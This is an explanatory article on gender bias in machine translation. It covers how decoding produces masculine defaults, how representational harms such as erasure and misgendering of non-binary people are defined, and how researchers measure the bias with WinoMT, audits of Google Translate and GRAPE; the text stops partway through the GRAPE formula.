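# Gender stereotypes in machine translation: representational harms and the limits of gender-aware fixes for non-binary people

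## How does a translation system end up choosing a person's gender?

Machine translation systems include specialised services such as Google Translate and DeepL, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some languages require speakers to specify a person's gender more often than others do, so a system often has to write "he" or "she", or a masculine or feminine job title, where the original had neither. Systems use masculine forms more often overall, but use feminine forms more often for a few occupations, such as nursing. Researchers call this gender bias in machine translation, and treat it as a harm when it misrepresents or leaves out a group of people.

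The survey *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) dates the first accounts of the problem to 2004, before the current technology. It became widely known through a 2014 column in *Nature* by the historian of science Londa Schiebinger. Spanish newspapers had interviewed her in Madrid, and when she put the articles through Google Translate, the English version repeatedly called her "he". In Mètode's *Interview with Londa Schiebinger*, she also recalls an occasional "it wrote". Spanish usually drops the subject pronoun, so a verb such as "dice" can mean "he says", "she says" or "it says", and the software had to supply the pronoun.

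In 2012, Schiebinger raised the problem with Google and several language-processing experts at a Harvard workshop. After about 20 minutes they said, "We can fix that!" In *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers and concluded that no single technical fix is likely to exist. They also concluded that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, still default to masculine forms.

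### Three types of language

Linguists commonly sort languages into three types by how they express people's gender, and one short sentence can show the difference.

Turkish and Finnish are *genderless* languages. Apart from a few word pairs, mostly for relatives, their vocabulary and grammar do not distinguish men from women. The Turkish sentence "O iyi bir arkadaş" can mean either "He is a good friend" or "She is a good friend", because the pronoun "o" means both "he" and "she".

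English and Danish are *notional gender* languages. They have gendered pronouns and some gendered nouns (actor, actress), but most words for people are the same for any gender. In "He/She is a good friend", only the pronoun changes.

Spanish and Arabic are *grammatical gender* languages, in which every noun belongs to a class such as masculine or feminine. Spanish uses "Él es un buen amigo" for a man and "Ella es una buena amiga" for a woman. The pronoun, article, adjective and noun all change, and only the verb "es" stays the same.

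This spreading of gender across the sentence is called *agreement*. The linguist Greville Corbett, whose definition appears in Grammaticon's *Number of genders*, defines a gender system by agreement, meaning that other words must take different forms depending on the type of noun. An object's grammatical gender is usually arbitrary (the moon is masculine in German and feminine in French), but the grammatical gender used for a person generally follows that person's gender.

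One English noun can therefore have several correct translations. Savoldi and colleagues give the example "The professor helped the kid". In Spanish, the professor may be "profesor" or "profesora" and the kid "niño" or "niña", which makes four translations. Some speakers also use the newly created forms "profesore" and "niñe", which bring the total to nine.

### Ambiguous sentences and sentences with a clue

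"The professor helped the kid" is an *ambiguous source* because it contains no clue to anyone's gender. Human translators face the same problem. Savoldi and colleagues' 2021 survey describes how Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca* never states the gender of a cook, and translators into five grammatical gender languages each made the cook either a man or a woman. No single choice like this can be called an error, so *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) locates the bias in the pattern across many translations, for instance when a system gives one profession the same gender every time.

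Other source sentences do contain a clue to the person's gender. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her", "her" most naturally refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should have "la doctora". A system can be plainly wrong when there is such a clue. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) shows two such errors that ChatGPT made in September 2025 when translating into Italian. It translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" with the feminine "la governante", and a farmer referred to as "she" with the masculine "il contadino".

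A clue to the person's gender may also lie outside the sentence. "I am happy" is "Je suis heureux" in French if the speaker is a man and "Je suis heureuse" if the speaker is a woman. *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way, 2019) points out that a human translator would look to the context, whereas most systems at the time translated each sentence in isolation. LLMs can take in far longer texts, so such clues are at least available to them.

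Which words need a gender also depends on the direction of translation. A system translating from English into Spanish usually has to choose a gender for a noun and the words that agree with it, while one translating from a genderless language has to choose a gender for the pronoun. The Finnish "hän" means both "he" and "she", yet in February 2025 both DeepL and Google Translate translated two sentences beginning with "hän", one about a doctor and one about a nurse, as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Singular "they" would have kept the gender open in English, but Spanish has no equally common pronoun for this purpose.

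Translation systems can get a person's gender wrong even when both languages have grammatical gender. Savoldi and colleagues describe a test from August 2024 in their 2025 review. In the Italian text, the speaker recalls wanting as a boy to be "un ballerino sexy" (a sexy dancer), and the wording is clearly masculine. DeepL and Google Translate translated the dancer as a woman in German, while ChatGPT and Gemini kept him a man.

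### From a small imbalance to a near-constant choice

Current systems, whether dedicated translators or LLMs, build a translation one piece at a time. The software first splits the source sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the source and the output so far. A decoding rule selects one token and adds it to the output, and this repeats until the translation is complete. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step.

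The model learns those probabilities in training, by adjusting itself to predict very large amounts of text. Dedicated translation systems learn from sentences paired with their translations, while LLMs learn mostly from text in single languages. If the source contains no clue to gender, the model can do little except reproduce how often each form appeared in similar contexts. In Spanish or Italian, the model often settles the gender when it produces the article, before the job title. After "la", the feminine noun follows almost automatically.

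Suppose a model translating "The doctor arrived late" into Spanish gives "el" a probability of 60% and "la" 40% (the numbers are invented). If the system samples, meaning it picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 60 of 100 translations will be masculine. If it always takes the likeliest token, all 100 will be. Sampling at a lower *temperature*, a setting *T*, gives a result between these two by increasing the likelier option's share. When there are two options, an option with probability *p* makes up *p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)) of the output. The table applies this formula to three invented starting probabilities.

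| Model's probability for the masculine form | Masculine output, sampling at *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.2 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 99.6% | 100% |

The last column shows that any majority, however slim, becomes the only output. This leads to a *masculine default* for most occupations, because masculine forms are more common in the training text. It also explains the feminine stereotype for "nurse", where the feminine form may be more common.

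Translation software has traditionally used *beam search*, a more thorough search for the most likely output. It keeps several partial translations, extends each one and discards the least probable. Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, compared it with sampling on German-to-English translation. They measured recall, roughly the share of cases in which a word in the human reference translation also appeared in the machine's. For "she", recall was 0.35 with sampling and 0.04 with beam search; for "her", it was 0.33 and 0.02. To make the two systems equal in overall quality, the team stopped training the beam-search model early, which may explain some of the gap.

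Their other tests used fully trained models and had similar results. From German and French into English, beam search favoured masculine pronouns. From English into German, it favoured "sie", which is more common in the training text than "er" ("he") because it can mean "she", "they" or "you". Beam search therefore favours the more frequent form, and the masculine bias comes from the training text. Switching to sampling is an unattractive fix, because it lowered the fully trained German-to-English model's score by 14 points on BLEU, the standard measure of overlap with human translations.

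A different experiment suggests that a model can often produce the right form without retraining. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) changed only the search, keeping differently gendered candidate translations and ranking them by the gender clues in the source. Accuracy rose strongly for three language pairs.

Manna and colleagues measured the masculine default directly in LLMs. They replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in a set of English test sentences and had three models, Llama 2 and two translation-tuned descendants, translate the result into Italian. These models are small and dated by 2026 standards. When the researchers' software could detect a gender in the job title, it was masculine in 75% to 86% of cases. They also examined the models' attention weights, which set how much each earlier word counts when the model computes the next one. In sentences the models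 got right, feminine pronouns received more attention than masculine ones. This fits the idea that a feminine pronoun has to override a masculine default while a masculine pronoun agrees with it, but the evidence is only a correlation.

### Where the imbalance comes from

In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues sort the causes into three categories that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum devised in 1996 for computer systems in general. The survey treats the categories as parts of a continuum.

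*Pre-existing bias* comes from society and reaches the system through its training text. A common example is Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. Vanmassenhove and colleagues found that women uttered only 32% to 33% of its sentences across ten language pairs, which reflects who held seats in the parliament. This imbalance matters most for sentences such as "I am happy", whose French translation depends on the speaker's gender. It is a weaker guide to how often the speeches mention female doctors or engineers, since women talk about men too.

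Other imbalances are harder to count. Spanish writers have traditionally used the masculine for people of either gender, and Ondoño-Soler and Forcada (2022), in *The Exacerbation of (Grammatical) Gender Stereotypes in English–Spanish Machine Translation*, add that in older texts women appear more often as housewives or unpaid carers than as workers. In English, a corpus search cited in the 2021 survey found 155 phrases like "woman doctor" or "lady doctor" and only 14 of "male doctor", as though a doctor were a man unless otherwise specified.

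*Technical bias* arises from how engineers build and test a system. Beam search is one source. Evaluation is another, because a system that leans masculine scores well if the test sentences have the same imbalance as the training text. More balanced data would not by itself solve the problem. In *Machine Translation*, a case study for her Gendered Innovations project, Schiebinger argued that a corpus with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns would make the errors random, so that women and men would both receive the wrong pronoun. She proposed that software first work out the gender of each person in the text and then translate accordingly, which can help only where the text contains a clue.

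*Emergent bias* appears when people use a system in circumstances its designers did not plan for, or when society's expectations change. For years, Google Translate gave only the masculine "professore" as the Italian translation of "professor". In 2018, after public attitudes had shifted, Google began to show "professoressa" beside it. Translations can also become training data. Gendered Innovations warns that each mistaken "he said" adds another masculine pronoun to the web, where developers gather training text.

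### Non-binary people and pronouns

Showing two forms helps only people whom one of them describes correctly. *Non-binary* is an umbrella term for gender identities that are not exclusively man or woman. It includes people who identify with no gender and people whose gender changes over time.

*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) explains that pronouns do not map one-to-one onto gender identities. Many non-binary people use singular "they", and others use "he", "she" or a newer pronoun such as "xe". Some people who use "they" are not non-binary. A person may also use several pronouns, or accept "she" at work and use "they" elsewhere. Among the 19 non-binary people who answered the paper's survey, 84% used "they", 26% "she" and 16% "he", and almost a third used more than one set. The sample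 was tiny, nearly all white and familiar with AI, so the percentages should not be generalised, but the overlap is enough to show that software cannot simply look up a person's pronouns from their gender identity.

"She" in a source sentence is good evidence that the person accepts feminine forms in that setting, but much weaker evidence that the person is a woman. "They" is harder to interpret. Manna and colleagues used it to stand for missing information, which is one of its ordinary uses in English. But when a non-binary person has chosen "they", the pronoun is itself a clue to how to refer to them, and a translation that uses either "el doctor" or "la doctora" ignores it.

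Dev and colleagues caution that "non-binary" is part of a Western, English-language way of describing gender and does not accurately describe identities such as the muxes of Oaxaca, Mexico, or the Jogappas of Karnataka, India.

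## What counts as a representational harm in a translation?

Researchers use the term *representational harm* to explain why a translation that makes a doctor masculine may be harmful even though it rarely leads to anyone losing a job or being refused a loan. They disagree about what the term covers, and the disagreement has practical effects. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose work included evaluating LLM-based systems for such harms. Seven said they could not use some published tests because the tests did not clearly define what they were meant to measure. Another complaint was that after running a test "you end up with a number" and still have to decide when that number is a problem.

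### Where the term comes from

In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented a paper that divided the harms of machine learning into two kinds. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) summarises the distinction. *Allocational harm* occurs when people in particular social groups unfairly lose access to important opportunities or resources, such as jobs, credit or housing. *Representational harm* occurs when outputs affect how people understand and regard a social group, and therefore its standing in society. Crawford presented the same division that year in "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference. According to Gizmodo, she pointed out that "bias" in machine learning usually meant a statistical error, such as a skewed sample, and that researchers paid less attention to its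 unequal effects on people.

In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues adapted Crawford's distinction to translation. They divided representational harm into under-representation and stereotyping.

*Under-representation* makes a group less visible, and it can affect three things:

- **Women.** A system may turn most of the women in a text into men.
- **Non-binary people.** A system may have no way to refer to them, for instance because it never produces gender-neutral forms.
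- **A group's own way of speaking.** A woman or a non-binary person may write about themselves and get back a translation in the masculine, or in other wording they would not choose. If translations consistently favour the dominant group's way of speaking, users may also come to think of it as the most correct or prestigious one.

*Stereotyping* spreads negative generalisations about a group. In the survey's examples, a system uses the feminine for "teacher" and the masculine for the more prestigious "lecturer", or uses the feminine for a lecturer whom the text calls pretty.

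If an automatically translated web page gives a woman scientist a masculine job title, it both hides the fact that she is a woman and supports the belief that scientists are men. Readers may not notice the error, because the translation is fluent.

### Finer types, including erasure

Katzman and colleagues proposed a finer classification for image tagging, in which software attaches descriptive words to photographs. They argue that a system causes representational harm when it helps reproduce harmful social hierarchies, by casting some groups as inferior and confining them to subordinate positions. They list four types (stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and reifying) and, as a separate concern, denying people the chance to identify themselves. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) count that concern as a fifth type. In *Sociotechnical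 Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and listed six types. The sixth, alienating, comes from Katzman and colleagues, who treat it as a form of erasing.

The right-hand column below applies the six types to translation, which none of these three papers studied.

| Type | What happens | Possible example in translation |
|---|---|---|
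| Stereotyping | The output reflects an over-generalised belief about a group | Doctors become men and nurses become women |
| Demeaning | The output casts a group as less worthy of respect | A woman who designs clothes becomes a "couturière", which in French suggests a seamstress; a man becomes a "couturier", a fashion designer |
| Erasing | The output fails to recognise a group | Everyone becomes either a man or a woman |
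| Alienating | The output ignores a group membership that matters to the events | "The women workers went on strike" becomes "los trabajadores", a Spanish masculine plural that hides that they were women |
| Denying self-identification | The system imposes a category on someone without their consent | A person who uses "they" becomes "él" ("he") |
| Reifying | The system treats social categories as natural and fixed | The software takes a first name as proof that someone is a man or a woman |

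*Erasure* is an especially important harm for non-binary people. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) use the term only for representing a group with the symbols of another, usually dominant, group. Other researchers also use it for leaving a group out altogether. A translation that calls a non-binary doctor "el doctor" represents that person with the forms used for men. Shelby and colleagues describe erasure as the extreme end of under-representation. A system with a strong masculine default still translates some people as women, but one that has only masculine and feminine forms may never translate anyone as recognisably non-binary.

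Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, offer a more exact definition (NLP, natural language processing, is the field that studies language software). They define erasure as "a de-emphasis of a target" and require anyone who alleges it to specify six things:

1. the *target*, meaning who or what disappears;
2. the *object of analysis*, such as a system's output;
3. the *base knowledge*, meaning the information that the output should reflect;
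4. the *background conditions*, meaning the unjust or otherwise undesirable patterns that the output should not repeat;
5. an *alternative* output that would repeat those patterns less;
6. the *de-emphasis* itself, meaning how the actual output gives the target less weight than the alternative does.

Their main example is a news summary that says a man died in an "officer-involved shooting", which obscures the role of the police compared with "police officers shot and killed him". They suggest translation as a good subject for further work because the original text can serve as the base knowledge.

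*Misgendering* means referring to a person with a gendered word that does not match their gender. Unlike erasure, which happens to a group, it happens to an individual, and either can occur without the other. A system that calls a particular woman "el doctor" misgenders her, even if it uses "la doctora" for other women. Readers of a system that never mentions gender may never learn that non-binary people exist, even though the system misgenders nobody.

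Katzman and colleagues make a similar distinction. They regard denying someone the chance to identify themselves as a harm to that individual, while representational harms, they say, affect all members of a group because they concern the group's standing. Repeated denials can also harm the group, for example when the available labels leave out non-binary people. They also warn that remedies can conflict. Removing gender labels stops software from imposing them on people, but it can also make a group invisible.

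### Allocational and quality-of-service harm

A system that translates every "engineer" with a masculine word causes a representational harm because it makes women engineers less visible, even if they lose nothing else.

Shelby and colleagues illustrate allocational harm with recruitment software that may rank men's CVs above those of other candidates, who then lose job opportunities. Translation software rarely makes such decisions itself, though an employer might make one after reading a translated CV.

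*Quality-of-service harm* occurs when a system works less well for some users. Savoldi and colleagues describe a woman who translates her own biography and has to correct the wrong masculine forms, which takes time and effort that a man would not need. Researchers later measured this extra work by timing people as they edited translations.

Papers on translation do not use these labels consistently. Savoldi and colleagues treat the translation service as a resource, so they count poor service as allocational harm, as does *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025). Manna and colleagues also use "allocational" for the under-representation of women in male-dominated professions, although a translation that under-represents women takes away visibility, not jobs. Engelmann and Susser add that poor service can itself lower a group's standing. Because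 of this overlap, asking who loses what is more informative than relying on a paper's label.

### Does the harm lie in the output or in people's minds?

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, argue that many writers confuse what a system does with the effects of what it does. To separate the two, they use the philosopher J. L. Austin's 1962 theory. Austin observed that people do things by speaking, such as asking or promising, and distinguished three aspects of an utterance. In "Can you pass the salt?", the *locution* is the words in their order. The *illocution* is what the speaker does in saying them, here making a request. The *perlocution* is the effect, such as someone passing the salt.

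Corvi and colleagues apply this to text-generating software. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as illocutionary acts, and the resulting harms as perlocutionary effects. Software has no intentions, so they define an output's meaning by its *uptake*, how a human reader interprets it.

By their definition, an output causes representational harm when it entrenches "one or more harmful social hierarchies". *Entrenchment* means "the further cementing in the world" of such a hierarchy. A *social hierarchy* is a systematic organisation of individuals or groups that gives some more power, status, privileges, resources and opportunities than others. Entrenchment happens "at the time of output generation", because producing a representation that involves the hierarchy is enough to entrench it. People's beliefs and feelings may also change, then or later, but the definition does not require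 this.

They define the three acts as follows:

- **Stereotyping** presents the members of a group as similar to one another and different from other groups, and treats the shared trait as a sign of who truly belongs. The trait can be good, bad or neutral, so this definition is broader than the one in Savoldi and colleagues' survey. Associating women with nursing can be stereotyping even though nursing is a respected job.
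- **Demeaning** disempowers a group by presenting it as different, without treating the trait as a sign of belonging.
- **Erasing** disempowers a group by making the hierarchy seem simpler, or its members more alike, than they are. One of the paper's examples is a denial that bisexuality exists.

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that representational harm occurs in people's minds. They surveyed existing definitions and found that most rely on observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. In their view, such behaviour is evidence of harm but not the harm itself. They also object that these definitions assume biased outputs change what people believe, even though readers can reason critically and draw on their own experience.

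Chien and Danks expand the definition to include changes in the "cognitive", "affective" and "emotional dimensions of mental representations" that "potentially result in harm" to an individual. Cognitive changes include changes in beliefs, attention and intentions, while affective ones concern whether something feels positive or negative and whether it prompts action. The resulting harm can be physical, psychological, social or of another kind. For example, software may label a loan applicant a credit risk but still approve the loan, and the applicant may then think less of themselves. In another example, male nurses face questions about their competence and masculinity, and such stereotypes can narrow the range of jobs people consider.

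Corvi and colleagues sort the items in three earlier classifications, including this proposal, by whether each describes an act, an immediate linguistic consequence of the act, or an effect in the world. Every item in Chien and Danks's classification describes an effect in the world, so they conclude that it complements their own list of acts.

Katzman and colleagues say that denying people the chance to identify themselves can lead to stereotyping or erasure. In the case study, Corvi and colleagues instead treat this denial as a consequence of assigning someone to a group. In the example, using "él" for a person who uses "they" assigns them to a group, which denies them the chance to identify themselves.

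Corvi and colleagues can still identify a representational harm without showing that anyone's mind changed, while Chien and Danks require some mental change. Both positions have drawbacks. If reproducing a hierarchy counts as cementing it by definition, no observation could show that a stereotyped output didn't cement it. Chien and Danks's definition can be tested with psychological questionnaires, but they admit that asking users to fill one in after every interaction would be impractical and could introduce further biases. For translation, much of the direct evidence about people's experience comes from personal reports, including those of the non-binary people Dev and colleagues surveyed.

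Applying Corvi and colleagues' account to translation extends it. An LLM that translates is a text-generating system of the kind they discuss, but most of their examples are sentences that make explicit claims about a group. A translation conveys someone else's statement, and the added gender is often marked only by an article or a word ending. Readers may also attribute the choice of gender to the original author.

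### Five test cases

Suppose a system translates "The doctor arrived late" as "El doctor llegó tarde", making a doctor of unspecified gender masculine. Corvi and colleagues discuss a comparable English sentence, "Sally is terrible at math", and do not classify it as stereotyping because it describes one individual and does not connect her performance to her gender. By the same reasoning, the Spanish sentence is not stereotyping, since it only describes a particular doctor as late. Katzman and colleagues' definition also concerns the standing of groups, which one sentence is unlikely to change.

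Liu and colleagues' definition leaves more room for doubt. They encourage researchers to consider whether a single output can be enough for erasure, and this translation adds a gender that the source did not have. Chien and Danks would need to know how the translation affected someone. If the doctor is a woman, the system has misgendered her, although it had no way of knowing her gender, and she may feel unrecognised if she reads it. Without such an effect, the sentence is weak evidence of representational harm.

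Suppose the system translates "doctor" as a man in every text that leaves the doctor's gender ambiguous. This clearly fits Savoldi and colleagues' category of under-representation, and Katzman and colleagues recognise unequal distributions as one way to detect stereotyping.

Corvi and colleagues' account has more difficulty with patterns across many translations, because it classifies individual outputs. If a thousand translations each pass the "Sally" test, the whole set passes too. They acknowledge that their framework does not yet cover distributions, and suggest adapting it to consider propositions instead of single utterances. Here the proposition would be that doctors are men, which no individual translation states.

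Chien and Danks note that a tiny change in one person's likelihood of applying for a job may not call for action, but many such changes across a group may. Evidence of these changes has to come from readers, since each sees only a few translations. The repeated choice is therefore good evidence of under-representation, but it does not show how much anyone's beliefs or ambitions have changed.

A system's output may match the real workforce, for example if 60% of doctors are men and 60% of translations about doctors are masculine. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) made this kind of comparison for Google Translate's translations from Hungarian, which has gender-neutral pronouns, into English. They compared the English pronouns with the shares of men and women in each occupation, both in Hungary and where the target language is spoken, and with a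 survey of which jobs Hungarians regard as masculine or feminine. They found bias against both genders, but much more often against women.

A system that matches the workforce's gender balance does not exaggerate the existing imbalance. Engelmann and Susser argue that this is not enough, because an accurate picture can still help keep a group in a lower position. They discuss Safiya Noble's study of image searches, in which "doctor" returned mostly men and "nurse" mostly women. The results were roughly accurate but could still reinforce the hierarchy.

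Engelmann and Susser propose a different test, which they take from the philosopher Nancy Fraser: whether a representation makes it harder for people to take part in society as equals. Fraser calls this equality *parity of participation*. She believes people have to settle such questions through public debate, so the test gives no automatic answer.

Chien and Danks counter that an association between a group and something negative is not always wrong. Software that describes less-educated people as less creditworthy may be describing the economy correctly, and removing the association could lead to people getting loans without the support they need. This argument is less convincing for an ambiguous translation. A lender needs some estimate of risk, but a reader does not need a guess about the doctor's gender to understand what a sentence says. The share of men in the profession also does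 not identify the doctor who arrived late. Comparing translations with the workforce is therefore a useful way to measure exaggeration, but a match does not rule out representational harm.

**An explicit singular "they" becomes masculine.** The source says, "Alex is non-binary. They are a doctor", and the translation calls Alex "él". This is the clearest of the five cases. All six parts of Liu and colleagues' definition are present:

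- The target is Alex's non-binary identity.
- The object of analysis is the translation.
- The base knowledge is the source text, which states that identity.
- The background condition is the common treatment of non-binary people as if they did not exist.
- The alternative is any translation that refers to Alex without making them a man.
- The de-emphasis is the replacement of "they" with "él".

Liu and colleagues allow alternatives that the system cannot produce, so a limited set of available forms is no defence.

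Corvi and colleagues would say the translation treats Alex as a man and so makes the gender hierarchy look simpler than it is. Katzman and colleagues would say it denies Alex the chance to identify themselves, and that it harms non-binary people as a group if the system does this regularly. Only Chien and Danks would need to know how the translation affected Alex or another reader before calling it a representational harm.

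This judgement applies only when "they" refers to a known non-binary person. In "A doctor should listen to their patients", "their" refers to any doctor, so a masculine translation is closer to the first case.

If a website automatically translates a page about a woman engineer and refers to her as a man, but no one ever opens the stored translation, then no harm has occurred under Chien and Danks's definition, because no one's thoughts or feelings have changed.

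Corvi and colleagues say that entrenchment occurs when the system generates the output, which suggests that the unread page is already harmful. But they also say that an output gets its meaning from a human reader's uptake, and no one has read this page. Without uptake, it is hard to say that the software has stereotyped or erased anyone. The more consistent reading is that entrenchment can begin with the output only if someone receives it.

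The page could still do harm indirectly if it became training data for later translations that people do read. *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages* (Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2024) also describes this risk.

### Is it only an error or a grammatical convention?

Where Spanish grammar forces a choice of gender, writers traditionally use the masculine. Savoldi and colleagues note that the Royal Spanish Academy has defended this practice. A critic could therefore say that "el doctor" follows a convention and implies nothing about doctors. On this view, if the doctor turns out to be a woman, the translation contains an error, like a wrong date.

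This objection works well against the first test case, because a single masculine form may be only a convention, and a human translator might have chosen it too. The objection is weaker against the overall pattern, for three reasons.

First, translation systems do not follow the convention consistently. If they used the masculine whenever gender was unknown, an ambiguous "nurse" would be masculine, but they often make it feminine. Ghosh and Chatterjee describe an earlier test in which GPT-3, an LLM now several years old, translated sentences about 50 occupations from Bengali, which has gender-neutral pronouns. The model used "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses. When a sentence also mentioned cooking or cleaning, it used "she" even for occupations it had previously translated with "he", a change that no grammatical rule requires.

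Second, grammar does not always require a translation to specify gender. English has singular "they", so GPT-3 could have left the gender unspecified in its translations from Bengali. Even in Spanish, a translator can sometimes rephrase a sentence to avoid marking gender, and software can show the user more than one version.

Third, the errors are systematic. A masculine default mainly affects women and non-binary people, whereas a wrong date could affect anyone. Ghosh and Chatterjee also argue that such errors are not "simple mistakes", because they impose a two-gender system with colonial roots on languages that handle gender differently. This is a historical interpretation, as their chapter presents no new data. The errors can fall unequally whether or not that interpretation is correct.

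The convention may not be neutral either. Savoldi and colleagues point out that the Danish word for a judge, "dommer", does not mark gender, yet Danish speakers tend to use "han" ("he") when they mean judges in general. Social expectations can therefore affect language even where grammar leaves gender open.

A translation can cause representational harm even if no one is to blame. Corvi and colleagues define the harm by its effects and do not require any intent. A developer may have had no better form available, which matters when deciding who is responsible, but the translation can still leave someone out.

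## How is gender stereotyping of occupational nouns measured, and how much remains?

Researchers count errors when the source text contains a clue to a person's gender, and look for patterns across many translations when it doesn't. Some recent LLMs follow a "he" or "she" in the source far more reliably than the commercial systems of 2019 did, but most systems still use masculine forms most of the time for a doctor or engineer whose gender the source doesn't specify.

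### WinoMT, a test with right answers

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, which many later studies reuse. It contains 3,888 English sentences from two older collections, Winogender and WinoBias, which test whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to. A typical sentence mentions two people by their jobs and then uses a pronoun for one of them. The set has about as many masculine pronouns as feminine ones, and about as many stereotypical pairings, such as a female nurse, as anti-stereotypical ones, such as a female doctor. US labour statistics determine which pairings count as stereotypical.

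One of the sentences is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", where the right answer for "doctor" is feminine. The test has four steps:

1. **Translate.** The system translates the sentence, here into Spanish. Suppose the result contains "el doctor" and "la enfermera".
2. **Align.** A program matches each English word with its counterpart in the translation, and finds that "the doctor" became "el doctor".
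3. **Read the gender.** Grammar software for the target language examines the article and the noun's ending. "El doctor" is masculine.
4. **Compare.** The right answer was feminine, so this translation is an error. The nurse does not count, because the sentence gives no clue to the nurse's gender.

Stanovsky and colleagues then calculate three scores for each system and language:

- Accuracy = sentences with the correct gender / all sentences
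- Δ*G* = *F*1 for men − *F*1 for women
- Δ*S* = *F*1 for stereotypical sentences − *F*1 for anti-stereotypical sentences

*F*1 combines precision and recall using the formula *F*1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For women, *precision* is the percentage of feminine translations that refer to women, and *recall* is the percentage of women who receive a feminine translation.

Suppose a system translates 100 sentences about men and 100 about women. It uses the masculine for 90 of the men and 60 of the women, and the feminine for everyone else. Its accuracy is 65%. For men, precision is 60% (90 of 150) and recall is 90%, so *F*1 is 72%. For women, precision is 80% (40 of 50) but recall is 40%, so *F*1 is 53%. Δ*G* is therefore about 19 points in favour of men.

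The team tested four commercial systems and two academic ones. The table gives some of the commercial results from 2019.

| System and target language | Accuracy (%) | Δ*G* | Δ*S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google Translate, Italian | 39.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Google Translate, Hebrew | 53.7 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
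| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |

Every system did better on stereotypical sentences in every language, and nearly all did better on men than on women. The exception was Microsoft Translator into German, which did equally well on men and women but 30 points better when the person's gender fitted the stereotype. The test therefore needs to measure both gaps.

A further experiment showed how strongly the systems relied on associations between words. The researchers added "pretty" before each woman's job title and "handsome" before each man's. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian, even though the pronoun already indicated the person's gender.

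The automatic scoring is fairly reliable. Native speakers checked 100 translations for each system and language, and agreed with the software 87% of the time on average and with each other 90% of the time. Some errors occur because the French article "l'" is the same for both genders, and because the Spanish "sastre" (tailor) had no feminine form that the software could recognise. The test sentences are artificial, and Stanovsky and colleagues warned that developers could easily tune a system to a set of this size without improving it elsewhere.

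### Early audits of Google Translate

Other researchers started from languages without gendered pronouns and recorded which English pronoun Google Translate supplied. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018) tested 1,019 job titles in April 2018, using sentences of the form "he/she is an engineer" in 12 such languages. The English translation had a masculine pronoun in 59% of cases, a feminine one in 12% and a neutral one in 16%. The rest had no identifiable pronoun. Women made up about 41% of the workforce in these occupations.

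The imbalance was largest in law and in science and technology. For science and technology jobs, 72% of the pronouns were masculine and 4% feminine, compared with 50% and 23% in healthcare. The share of feminine pronouns also varied by source language and was 34% for Finnish but only 4% for Malay. Most pronouns in translations from Basque were neutral.

Farkas and Németh's audit of Hungarian, from April 2020, dealt with a problem in such comparisons. Google Translate gave one fixed answer for each sentence, so it could not have matched a profession that is 60% women even if its developers had wanted it to. Farkas and Németh therefore compared it with the best possible fixed answer. They define the error *E* as the percentage of workers whom the chosen pronoun does not fit, and *E*₀ as the smallest error that any single pronoun could achieve:

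Bias = (*E* − *E*₀) / *E*₀

In Hungary, 73% of statisticians are women, so "she" leaves out 27% of them and "he" leaves out 73%. Google Translate used "he", so its bias score for statisticians was (73 − 27) / 27, or about 1.7. A score of 0 means the system chose the majority gender.

Google Translate used "he" for 67% of the occupations in which most Hungarian workers are women, but "she" for only 14% of those in which most are men. Among the 100 jobs covered by a survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults, the pronoun conflicted with the public's view for 20% and with the census for 30%, so the translations were closer to public stereotypes than to the actual makeup of the workforce.

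These audits are now mainly of historical interest. They also depended on one short sentence pattern, and Farkas and Németh found that capitalising the first letter of a Hungarian sentence could change the pronoun in the English translation.

### GRAPE, a test without right answers

WinoMT cannot score an ambiguous sentence such as "The doctor arrived late", which has no single right answer. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues therefore developed GRAPE (Gender Ratio Probabilities), a score for a whole set of translations:

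GRAPE = (*p* − *r*) / *r*

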